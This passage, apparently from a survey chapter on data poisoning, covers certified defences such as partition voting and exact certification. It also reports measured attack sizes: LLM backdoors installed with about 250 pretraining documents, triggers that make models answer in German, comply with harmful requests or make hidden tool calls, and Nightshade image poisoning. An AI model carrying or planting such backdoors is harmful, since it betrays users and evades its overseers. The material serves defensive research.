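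Hennig's results concern the best possible fit, which a network trained in small steps may never reach. He proved that one point can destroy a cluster in the best fit, but a network that never reaches that fit could survive the attack. A network could also stop at a worse solution in which a category is missing, even if his guarantees hold for the best fit. Clustering software has the same difficulty, but an analyst can often restart it many times. *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models* (2025) analyses the steps of a fitting algorithm under contamination as well as the final estimate, for a family of models that includes mixtures, but it still defines breakdown as an estimate going to infinity.

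The distance between categories is a deeper problem. In clustering, the distance between two groups of clean points stays the same whatever the adversary adds, but a network learns its features from the poisoned data, so the poison may change these distances. Buses and lorries may be far apart in the features of a network trained on clean images and closer together after training on poisoned ones. Applying a clustering theorem to the distances from the clean network would assume that the poison leaves the features unchanged.

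That assumption holds if the features come from an earlier, unpoisoned training run and the owner trains only the last layer on the new data. The learner is then a linear classifier on fixed features. Lu and colleagues note that their exact results for linear models extend to this case. The other bounds for linear classifiers also apply if the last layer uses the loss and training method those bounds assume. None of these bounds is guaranteed to hold if the owner retrains the whole network.

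## Certificates that a network's prediction survives a given number of poisoned examples

When an owner trains a network on poisoned data, it is hard to work out how one bad example will change the learned features. A guarantee is still possible if each example is used to train only one of many networks. The owner splits the training data into separate parts, trains a network on each part, and lets the networks vote. A poisoned example may ruin the network trained on it, but it cannot affect the others.

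### One vote for each part of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a certificate. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

1. A hash function, which turns each example into a number, assigns the example to one of p parts. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by p.
2. The owner trains one network on each part, with the examples in sorted order and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same network.
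3. Each network votes on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The hash must depend only on the example. If the owner assigned examples to parts in turn as they arrived, inserting one at the start would move every later example to a different part, and all the networks could change.

An inserted or removed example alters one part, so it changes at most one vote. At worst, a network switches from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Let v_a be the number of votes for the winning label a, and v_b the number for another label b. The prediction cannot change under any attack of size up to

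r = ⌊ ( v_a − max_b (v_b + t_b) ) / 2 ⌋,

where t_b is 1 if b comes before a in the list and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose that 34 of 50 networks vote "bus", ten vote "lorry" and six vote for other labels. Switching 12 votes from "bus" to "lorry" produces a tie at 22. If "bus" comes first in the list, it wins the tie, so r is 12 and the adversary needs at least 13 poisoned examples. If "lorry" comes first, it wins the tie, so r is (34 − 11)/2, rounded down to 11.

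A changed label normally counts as two changes. But with the pixel-sum hash, the relabelled example stays in the same part, so a certificate of 12 covers 12 changed labels rather than six.

The owner usually has only the training set as received, which may already be poisoned. The guarantee still applies because it works in both directions. If r is 12 on the received data and the adversary made at most 12 changes, the clean data would have given the same label. The same reasoning covers backdoors. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this assumes only that the trigger does not already fool networks trained on clean data.

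### What voting could certify

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 labels. The last column of the table gives the largest attack size at which at least half of the test images were guaranteed to keep their correct label.

| Data set (training images) | Parts | Accuracy of one network (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
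| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
| MNIST (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |
| GTSRB (39,209) | 50 | 73.94 | 89.20 | 20 |
| GTSRB (39,209) | 100 | 35.64 | 55.90 | 4 |

On MNIST, with the training set split into 3,000 parts, each network learned from about 20 images and was wrong half the time, yet their vote was right on 93% of test images. CIFAR-10 is much harder, and nine poisoned images are only 0.018% of its training set. Training all 50 CIFAR-10 networks one after another took only about 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

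A certificate cannot exceed p/2, which it reaches when all the networks agree. Using more parts raises this limit but makes each network less accurate. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts lowered the median certificate from nine to five, because the vote was right on little more than half the images. The easiest images still got larger certificates, and the share of images certified against 20 changes rose from about 19% to 34%.

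Levine and Feizi also considered an adversary who can change only labels. Because the images can be trusted, all the networks can share features learned from the whole training set without its labels, and each network learns only from the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 parts, this version reached 89% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. Much of DPA's weakness on photographs therefore seems to come from having to learn features from a few images at a time.

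### Getting more from each example

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned example lands in a part whose network votes for the winner. Poisoning a network that already votes for the runner-up doesn't help the adversary, but the adversary can avoid such networks because the parts don't overlap. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, make such networks harder to avoid.

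Finite Aggregation splits the data into p·d pieces and trains p·d networks. Each piece goes to d networks and each network gets d pieces, so each network still trains on 1/p of the data. One poisoned example can now change d votes, but those d networks usually disagree. Suppose d is 4, and the networks that use one piece vote "bus", "bus", "lorry" and "van". Changing all four votes to "lorry" reduces the lead of "bus" over "lorry" by 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5. The reduction would be 8 under the DPA count.

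In general, poisoning piece j reduces the lead by at most a share

(1 + a_j − b_j)/p

of all votes, where a_j and b_j are the shares of its d networks that vote for the winner and the runner-up. To certify g poisoned examples, the method adds up this loss for the g most damaging pieces and checks that the lead survives, for every possible runner-up.

In the vote of 34 to 10, 68% of the networks chose "bus" and 20% chose "lorry". If Finite Aggregation produced the same shares, poisoning an average piece would reduce the lead by at most 1.48/p instead of 2/p, which could raise the certificate from 12 to at most 16. The actual gain is smaller because the theorem has to assume that the attacker poisons the pieces that reduce the lead most. On CIFAR-10, with p = 50 and d = 32, 38% of the test images got a larger certificate, and it grew by 1.18 on average. The share of images certified against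 ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gains were about three percentage points on MNIST and five on GTSRB. Accuracy hardly changed, but the owner had to train 1,600 networks instead of 50.

The same three researchers gained much more by improving the learner. They used data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. With a standard set of alterations, Wang and colleagues found that networks needed half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on GTSRB. This let them split the data into more parts, which roughly doubled the attack size that DPA tolerated on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB, at similar certified accuracy. If their lethal dose conjecture is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the main way left to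 improve it is to use learners that need less data.

A defence based on nearest neighbours tolerated many more poisoned examples than DPA on CIFAR-10 when low accuracy was acceptable. It compared images using hand-designed features, so it did not have to learn them. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA a learner with the same features, DPA became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence.

### How many parts the data can support

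Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Parts | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Highest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53 | 0 |
| 3 | 35.92 | 1 |
| 4 | 32.06 | 2 |
| 7 | 25.96 | 3 |
| 9 | 23.57 | 4 |
| 16 | 18.29 | 8 |

Splitting the data into three parts lowers accuracy by almost 17 points and gives a certificate that covers one poisoned image. Wang and Feizi also used narrower networks when there were more parts, to save computing time, but this explains little of the loss, because a single network as narrow as those in the four-part vote reached 50.72% accuracy when trained on all the data.

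Splitting the training data reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. The correct label was among the 100 best guesses for 97% of images with one network and for 83% with the data split into 16 parts. Training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single wide one, but labelling the 50,000 validation images took up to eight times as long.

The owner can estimate how many parts the data will support before training the whole ensemble. Wang and Feizi suggest finding how many examples one network needs for acceptable accuracy, then dividing the size of the training set by that number. If 100,000 ImageNet images were enough, the training set could be split into 12 parts, and the certificate would cover at most six poisoned examples.

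This loss of accuracy is probably greatest for rare categories. A network cannot be expected to vote for a label that never appears in its part, so a category with m training examples gets at most m votes, and its certificate is at most m/2. Suppose a category has 20 examples, spread at random over 50 parts. About 33 of the parts will contain none of them, which leaves about 17 possible votes. If more than 17 of the other networks agree on the same wrong label, that label wins even without any poisoning. A category with 1,000 examples has about 20 in each part, so it doesn't have this problem. The claim about rare categories is an inference from these counts, since the accuracy figures above are averages over all labels.

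Voting can also resist attacks far larger than its certificate covers. Wang and Feizi put a black square in the centre of randomly chosen ImageNet training images and gave them all the same label. With a one-pixel square and 1,281 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 67% of test images for a single network, but on only 0.35% for a vote of 16 networks, whose certificates can cover at most eight poisoned images. With a square of 16 by 16 pixels and 32 poisoned images, it worked on 70% of test images for the single network and 23% for the vote. With 128 poisoned images, it worked on 84% for the vote.

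The certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a network, but controlling these networks took several. Wang and Feizi add that such attacks become less effective when the training set and the number of poisoned examples shrink in proportion, as they do when the data is split.

### Bounds on every possible training run

Other methods certify a single network, which is what most owners deploy, by following its training step by step. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-CERT. Both fix the starting weights and the order of the examples. After each step, they calculate a range for the weights that includes every value an allowed attack could have produced. If all networks within the final range give a test input the same label, no allowed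 attack can change that prediction.

The difficulty is that the ranges grow. Suppose each example's gradient for some weight lies between −1 and 1, each batch of 100 examples may contain one poisoned example, and the learning rate is 0.1. The poisoned example alone can widen that weight's range by 0.002 per step, or by 2 after 1,000 steps. The clean examples widen it further, because their gradients depend on weights that are now uncertain. Computing the ranges one step at a time also allows for an adversary who picks a new worst example at every step, although a real poisoned example stays the same throughout training.

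The resulting bounds are valid but often too loose to be useful. Sosnin and colleagues, some of whom developed Abstract Gradient Training, say this approach scales to large models. But on the small data sets in their new paper, the earlier methods could guarantee only 0% test accuracy.

### Finding the worst attack exactly

The new method by Sosnin and colleagues removes the looseness by treating the whole training run as one optimisation problem. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the adversary alters the example and 0 otherwise, and at most g of these variables can be 1. Equations describe every weight update and every test prediction. A solver searches for the altered data that do the most damage.

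During the search, the solver tracks the damage done by the most harmful attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack can do. When the two are equal, the solver has found the worst possible attack. If it runs out of time first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

The adversary can change features and labels by limited amounts, or replace examples with any others from a bounded region, but cannot change the size of the training set. The certificate holds only for one random seed. The equations can describe neural networks, but all the experiments used a model with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. Each run had a time limit of one hour.

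On Halfmoons, an artificial set of 100 training points in two classes, the solver could prove which attack was worst for up to five changed labels, but for six or more it ran out of time and returned only a limit. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. The solver does not have to try them all, but its limits also become weaker as g grows. On the largest data set, 320 medical records for a regression task, the solver found the most disruptive way to change 50 of the target values by up to 0.5, and the training loss then swung up and down instead of settling.

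For graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, researchers have used an approximation that makes exact certificates easier to compute. Sosnin and colleagues describe a certificate by Sabanayagam and colleagues against changed labels, based on the neural tangent kernel. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, training the network is equivalent to training a method with a fixed similarity function, the kernel. Poisoned labels cannot alter this function, so the certificate does not have to account for features that shift during training. The certificate is exact only in that limit, so its value for a real network depends on how good the approximation is. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, cite similar work by Gosch and colleagues, who also consider changes to the links.

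### Random samples and noise against backdoors

Rose and Oprea themselves return to averaging over many learners, and so do not certify a single network. Each learner trains on a random sample of the data, with random noise added to the features and sometimes to the labels. The method adds the same kind of noise to the test input. The adversary faces four separate limits:

- how many training examples they alter,
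- how far they move the features of each one,
- how far they change its label,
- how far they move the test input, for example by adding a trigger.

They cannot insert or remove examples.

An f-divergence, such as total variation distance, measures how much two probability distributions differ. If poisoning barely changes the distribution of the noisy training samples, the learners' average vote cannot change much.

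Suppose the adversary has altered 2% of the training examples, and each learner draws 50 examples at random, with replacement. A sample contains no altered examples with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Without noise, we have to assume that the adversary controls the votes of the other 64% of learners, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote.

Now let the learners add Gaussian noise with spread σ to every feature, and let the adversary move each altered example by a distance of at most σ. For a sample with s altered examples, the total variation distance from its clean version is at most

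2Φ(√s/2) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. This is 0.38 when s is 1. Averaged over all samples, it comes to about 0.29. The winner's vote share can fall by at most that much and the runner-up's can rise by at most that much, so any lead above 58 percentage points is safe.

Rose and Oprea tested their method against backdoor attacks on MNIST images of ones and sevens, using 10,000 learners. The adversary could move each altered training image, and the test image, by a distance of 1. With 2% of the training images altered, or about 260, more than 45% of the test images were still certified to get the correct label. An earlier method that adds noise but does not draw samples could certify nothing useful once more than 0.5% were altered. Rose and Oprea's method estimates vote shares from a finite number of learners, so its certificates hold with 99.9%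 confidence rather than with certainty.

The permitted trigger is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white moves an image by a distance of 1. A sticker that does this to nine pixels moves the image by 3, so these results do not cover it. On MNIST, against attacks without a trigger, limiting the adversary's changes to a distance of 2 per image was hardly better than setting no limit.

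Training also takes a lot of compute. Rose and Oprea used 1,000 learners for CIFAR-10 and list the need for thousands of learners as a limitation. Adding noise to labels helped only when there were two labels. With ones and sevens as the two labels, some certificates extended to 3.5% of the training set.

### From one prediction to a whole category

Each of these certificates covers the prediction for one input. Together, they also give a lower bound on a category's test accuracy, which is the fraction of its test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least g. No attack of size g can change those predictions, so the category's test accuracy cannot fall below that fraction.

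The table shows the result for a category whose certificates are distributed like those of CIFAR-10 as a whole, under DPA with 50 parts.

| Attack size | Share of test images certain to keep the correct label |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 15 | 33% |
| 20 | 19% |

The median certificate is nine, so the adversary needs at least ten changes to make the vote recognise fewer than half of the category's test images, and more than 20 if the category counts as lost only when none are recognised. For a false category, the owner can make the same count on images with a sticker added. Images whose certificates are at least as large as the number of changes are guaranteed to keep the labels that clean training would give them.

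The count is certain only for the test images it covers. If a category has 1,000 test images, the share among future images will probably be within about three percentage points of the measured share, but with only 20 test images the error could easily be 20 points.

The bound is also conservative because it lets the adversary choose a different set of poisoned examples for each image, as does the lethal dose conjecture when extended to a whole test set.

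Suppose that 34 networks vote "bus" and 10 vote "lorry" on every test image of a bus, but that different networks are wrong about different images. Counting the images that are individually certified guarantees nothing once there are 13 poisoned examples. However, to change the prediction on one particular image with 13, the adversary has to choose almost only networks that classify it correctly. On a typical other image, about 68% of those networks are right and 20% already vote "lorry". Each poisoned example therefore reduces the lead on that image by about 1.48 votes on average, so 13 remove only about 19 of the 24 votes, and most images are still classified correctly. Changing the prediction on half of the images with one set would take about 17 poisoned examples, even if each example gave the adversary full control of a network.

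In their paper on Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues measured this difference for an attack size of one. On CIFAR-10, with 50 parts, the vote classified 70.15% of the clean test images correctly. Counting certificates guaranteed 67.85%, while the worst single change would have left 68.79% correct. On MNIST there was no difference. The gap may well be larger for bigger attacks, but it is much harder to calculate because there are about ten billion ways to choose ten of the 50 parts, compared with 50 ways to choose one.

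## Counts measured in large neural networks

Certificates give a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed, and successful attacks give an upper bound. Researchers have recorded successful attacks on networks with billions of parameters. In these experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed to create a category hardly depended on the amount of clean data, while the number needed to destroy one grew with the amount of clean data that supported it.

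### 250 documents at every size

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of example conversations. The model has no list of labels, but a backdoor can still create a category consisting of all prompts that contain the trigger.

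Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, which needs about 260 billion training tokens, that is 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs that many.

The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish, into each training set at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds.

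The measure of success was how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's output, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it seems to choose between at each step. An increase of 50 already means noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. So m, the smallest number that works, is at most 250 in each of these set-ups, though the failures with 100 documents do not prove that m is above 100.

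Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution of the poison by more clean text. The extra runs with the two smaller model sizes help separate these effects. With model size fixed, quadrupling the clean text made little difference to the attack.

Souly and colleagues then tried a subtler response, a switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In a related test, they resumed training after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches (a batch is the set of examples used for one update of the weights). Four fully poisoned batches were enough in all three cases, although the last model had trained on four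 times as much clean text as the first.

The model needed more poisoned examples when they made up half of a batch instead of a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that it has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 1,024 poisoned ones last for about ten updates at the lower density but only two at the higher. The gap between poisoned batches mattered little. An attacker who scatters documents over the web would rarely get many of them into the same batch, so the attack should not need these extra examples.

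### Fine-tuning, and counts from 2026

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern with fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-answer pairs. At all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it switch to German on more than 80% of prompts containing the trigger. They also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the amount of clean data again had little effect.

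Souly and colleagues fitted curves to both experiments, which suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with log log n, where n is the size of the training set. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples would raise the number needed by between three and five. They warn that other formulas could fit the same range about as well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, had a much larger effect on GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate at the lowest learning rate, and 20 at a rate 16 times higher.

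Later experiments found quite different numbers for other behaviours.

| Experiment | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 |
| *MetaBackdoor*, fine-tuning | Attacker's chosen output, triggered by the length of the input | 90 gave 91% success on average |
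| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | A hidden call to an outside tool | None worked below 750, common from about 1,000 |

*SilentCall* (2026) comes closest to a replication, because it varied the number of poisoned examples and their share separately. It counts a backdoor as installed if it works on at least 90% of prompts with the trigger. Below 750 poisoned examples, the attack never succeeded at any level of clean data. At 750 it was unreliable, even when the poisoned examples made up 49% of the training set. Sorting the runs by share instead of number showed no steady trend. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict it.

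*MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as its trigger instead of a phrase, yet its count of 90 is close to the count for the German answers. The higher count in *SilentCall* may mean that more complicated behaviour takes more examples to learn. The experiments also differ in their models and training settings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same doubt about the figure of 250, because gibberish is a simple target and the largest model in that experiment was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The result makes poisoning of web data more plausible, but it does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak private data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether the number of documents needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour.

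### What further clean training removes

A category created by poisoning can fade with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, the trigger's success rate slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures and draw no rule from them.

Fine-tuning removed the behaviour more thoroughly. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues used German questions with English answers as the correction. About 100 of these cut the success rate to below 30%, although none contained the trigger. A similar correction brought Pythia's rate almost to zero.

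The 250 poisoned examples install a response by the end of pretraining, but a finished product goes through further training. Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive that training as inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived it. Another found that survival was more likely in larger models, but its backdoors were installed after pretraining.

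*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed poisoned models through three later stages of training, which used example answers, preferences and reinforcement learning. In its main test, which used requests for shell commands, the models never produced the attacker's output on a clean prompt after any of those stages. They also performed as well on clean prompts as unpoisoned models did.

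### Making a model draw cats for dogs

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for destroying a category in models that generate images from text. The category is a concept such as "dog". After a successful attack, a request for a dog produces some other object, such as a cat. The developers offer the tool to artists as a deterrent against companies that train on their work without permission.

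These models train on hundreds of millions of captioned images, but only a small part of that data concerns any single concept, so an attack may need fewer than millions of poisoned images. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" is associated with about 0.1% of the images. More than 92% of concepts are each associated with less than 0.04%, or fewer than 240,000 images. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity.

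They first tried plain mislabelling, with pictures of cats captioned as dogs. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images, of which about 2,260 on average related to the concept under attack. With 500 mislabelled images added, human raters judged 82% of the model's pictures of the concept to be wrong, and with 1,000 added, 98%.

Nightshade instead uses pictures that look correct. A person sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but small changes to the pixels give the picture features close to those of a cat. Across four models, the attack succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 such images and more than 84% of the time with 200. These rates understate the damage, because some pictures that still counted as correct had defects, such as a dog with six legs. With 25 poisoned images, raters found only 40% of the pictures counted as correct usable.

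Shan and colleagues added clean images related to the target concept and measured how many poisoned images the attack then needed to succeed more than 90% of the time. The number grew in proportion to the number of clean images and averaged about 2% of it. At that rate, a concept with 100,000 related images would take about 2,000 poisoned ones.

Images of related concepts, such as puppies and wolves, make a model's concept of "dog" harder to poison. The combined frequency of a concept and its related concepts predicted resistance to poisoning better than the concept's own frequency. Poisoning "dog" also damages "puppy" and "husky". The table gives poisoning success rates by distance from the target concept in the model's representation of text.

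| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Unpoisoned models draw the wrong thing in up to 8% of cases by this measure, so the last row shows no detectable effect. The attack destroys perhaps 20 related concepts and damages about 50 more, so a user cannot avoid it by rewording the prompt to ask for a "big puppy".

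Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 500 images, then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still worked 84% of the time. The damage lasted longer than the trigger responses in fine-tuned language models.

It is less certain that the altered images reach the training set. Shan and colleagues tested a filter that checks whether picture and caption match. It caught 89% of the plainly mislabelled images but only 47% of Nightshade's, and it also discarded 10% of the clean data. Later detectors do better. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found that Nightshade's changes are consistently detectable and have a regular structure closely tied to the picture's content. They describe a tool called LightShed, which learns to reconstruct the changes and subtract them. The counts for Nightshade therefore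 apply to images that reach training without such cleaning.

### Whether larger models are more exposed

If larger models need fewer examples to learn something, they may also need fewer poisoned ones. *Fragile Giants* tested this for subpopulations in 1,626 poisoning runs. Gupta and colleagues flipped at least half of the labels in one subpopulation and measured how much accuracy on it fell. They used census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities, and tested several sizes of network on each.

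With two thirds of a group's labels flipped, the largest networks lost 89% more accuracy than the smallest on the census data, 45% more on the comments and 22% more on the photographs. With half flipped, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero.

The averages don't show how strongly the loss of accuracy depends on the size of the group. In one group of 314 comments, where two thirds of the labels (about 209) were flipped, the smallest language model lost two percentage points of accuracy, while a larger one lost 82. On the largest groups, all the models lost about the same amount. On the smallest groups, they lost very little, with average losses of four points for the comments and nine for the photographs.

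This last result goes against the theorem that a subpopulation's own majority decides its label, since two thirds of the labels were false. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks did not treat these small groups as separate. A group that a researcher defines by hair colour and age may not be a category for the network, which may instead label its members like similar people outside the group. In the census data, where the inputs include the features that define the groups, a group making up 3% of the data could lose up to 80 points.

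A larger network can draw finer distinctions, and it seems to become more vulnerable to poisoning when it starts to treat a group separately. The evidence comes only from networks that are small by current standards. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, which found that larger language models were generally easier to poison with backdoors, except in the Gemma-2 family.

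### Why some counts stay constant and others grow

A possible explanation is that if a trigger never appears in clean text, nothing there contradicts the poisoned examples. More clean text adds no evidence about what should follow the trigger, so the attacker needs only enough examples for the network to learn the pattern. An established category does have clean examples that contradict the poisoned ones, and their number grows with the data set. The experiments support this explanation only in part.

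The German answers from GPT-3.5-turbo are good evidence for it. Every clean example was an English question with an English answer, and differed from the poisoned examples only in lacking the trigger and in the language of the answer. Adding a hundred times as many of these clean examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The Llama experiment is a weaker test because its extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions. Refused harmful requests compete more directly with the poison, but their number always equalled the number of poisoned examples.

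*SilentCall* fits the explanation too. Its clean examples did not stop the backdoor from forming, but they kept it conditional on the trigger. With at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models reacted to no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. Clean examples do affect the model's response to those prompts, and they outweigh the poisoned ones.

Taken literally, though, the idea predicts that one poisoned example should be enough, because one distant point can open a new cluster when the method estimates the number of clusters. The actual counts run from 50 to 1,000. A network learns by small updates, so it must be trained on the trigger repeatedly before it separates prompts containing it from the rest. The effects of the learning rate and of packing poison into few batches both support this explanation.

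The absence of competing examples makes it harder to explain why the trigger response fades. Clean text without the trigger does not contradict the response, yet further training on it weakened the response. This is probably because the network uses the same weights for many inputs, so updates on clean prompts also disrupt how it handles triggered ones. Poisoned examples spread throughout training keep renewing the response, unlike those confined to the start. Constant counts may therefore depend on when the poison arrives as well as on the absence of competing examples.

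For destruction, Nightshade's counts grow proportionally, as the explanation predicts and in the same form as the subpopulation theorem and the lethal dose conjecture. But a small minority of poisoned images was enough. Even the plain attack needed only 500 mislabelled images against 2,260 clean ones. Shan and colleagues argue that clean images differ so much in content and captions that their effects on the weights partly cancel, while poisoned images all shift the weights in the same direction. Tightly packed outliers had a similar advantage over genuine points in mixture models with a fixed noise level.

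Shan and colleagues poisoned three of their four models during an update with 100,000 new images. Developers had already trained these models on hundreds of millions of images, with about 986,000 related to each target concept. Two per cent of 986,000 is nearly 20,000, yet 100 to 200 poisoned images were enough. If the update had the same mix as the original data, only about 160 of its clean images related to the concept, roughly the same as the number of poisoned images. Old data apparently counted for much less than data in the current round of training. For a model that its owner keeps updating, the relevant clean examples may be those in the latest update.

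A more direct test would add clean documents in which normal text follows the trigger. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should grow with the number of these clean documents. Souly and colleagues did not vary how many clean documents contained the trigger.

### Overall damage follows a different curve

An attacker may also want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how perplexity on clean data depends on the share of poison. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. They pretrained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, adding either gibberish or a switch to French after a trigger. They paired each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design, number of training tokens and training schedule.

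Let Δ be the relative increase in perplexity over the clean twin and ε the share of poisoned tokens. The measurements roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ,

where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth model would give a = 2. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, with a clean loss of θ²/2 and a loss on the poison of (θ − 1)²/2. Training on a mixture with a share ε of poison minimises

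(1 − ε) · θ²/2 + ε · (θ − 1)²/2,

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The parameter has moved in proportion to the poison, but the clean loss has risen only to ε²/2, because it is flat at its lowest point. Doubling the share of poison quadruples the damage.

The general proof is the same for any number of parameters. It assumes that the losses are analytic (described by a power series) near the clean optimum, and that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction there. The best parameters then move by an amount proportional to ε, plus smaller terms in ε², ε³ and so on. The damage starts with ε² because the clean loss has no slope at its minimum. Only whole powers can appear, so an exponent such as 1.5 requires something that is not smooth.

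The proposed source of the fractional powers is rare but informative data. A learner can limit the influence of extreme examples by clipping them at a level τ. A higher τ preserves more of the information in rare clean examples, but it also lets each poisoned example do more harm. The best τ depends on ε, and this dependence produces the fractional powers. Halder and colleagues exactly solve a regression model of this kind, in which each example carries information about only one parameter and a clean value exceeds t with probability t^(−q).

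The answer depends on how much clean data there is per parameter:

- If each parameter has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. A share of parameters proportional to ε gets an error of order τ², so the total damage is of order τ^(−q) + ετ². With the best τ, this becomes ε^(q/(q+2)).
- If each parameter has many clean examples, they dilute the poison. Every parameter moves by about ετ, and the damage is of order (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)². With the best τ, this becomes ε^(2−2/q).

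For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the share of poison to a hundredth of its original value then reduces the damage tenfold where clean data is scarce and a hundredfold where it is ample. The first case resembles a trigger that never appears in clean examples, and the second resembles an established category, although the model has no triggers or categories.

The link between this model and language models is much less secure than the proofs. It requires further assumptions about how training proceeds, which Halder and colleagues state as hypotheses. Part of the effect may also have simpler explanations. Training normally stops before the clean loss reaches its minimum, so some slope remains and adds a term proportional to ε. A poisoned model with the same token budget is also trained on fewer clean tokens, which should add another linear term. Over a limited range of shares,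 the sum of a linear and a squared term can look much like a power between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues include the linear term in their analysis but argue that it alone cannot explain the exponents of their larger models. They agree that small shares need more careful study.

### A gradual rise and the breakdown point

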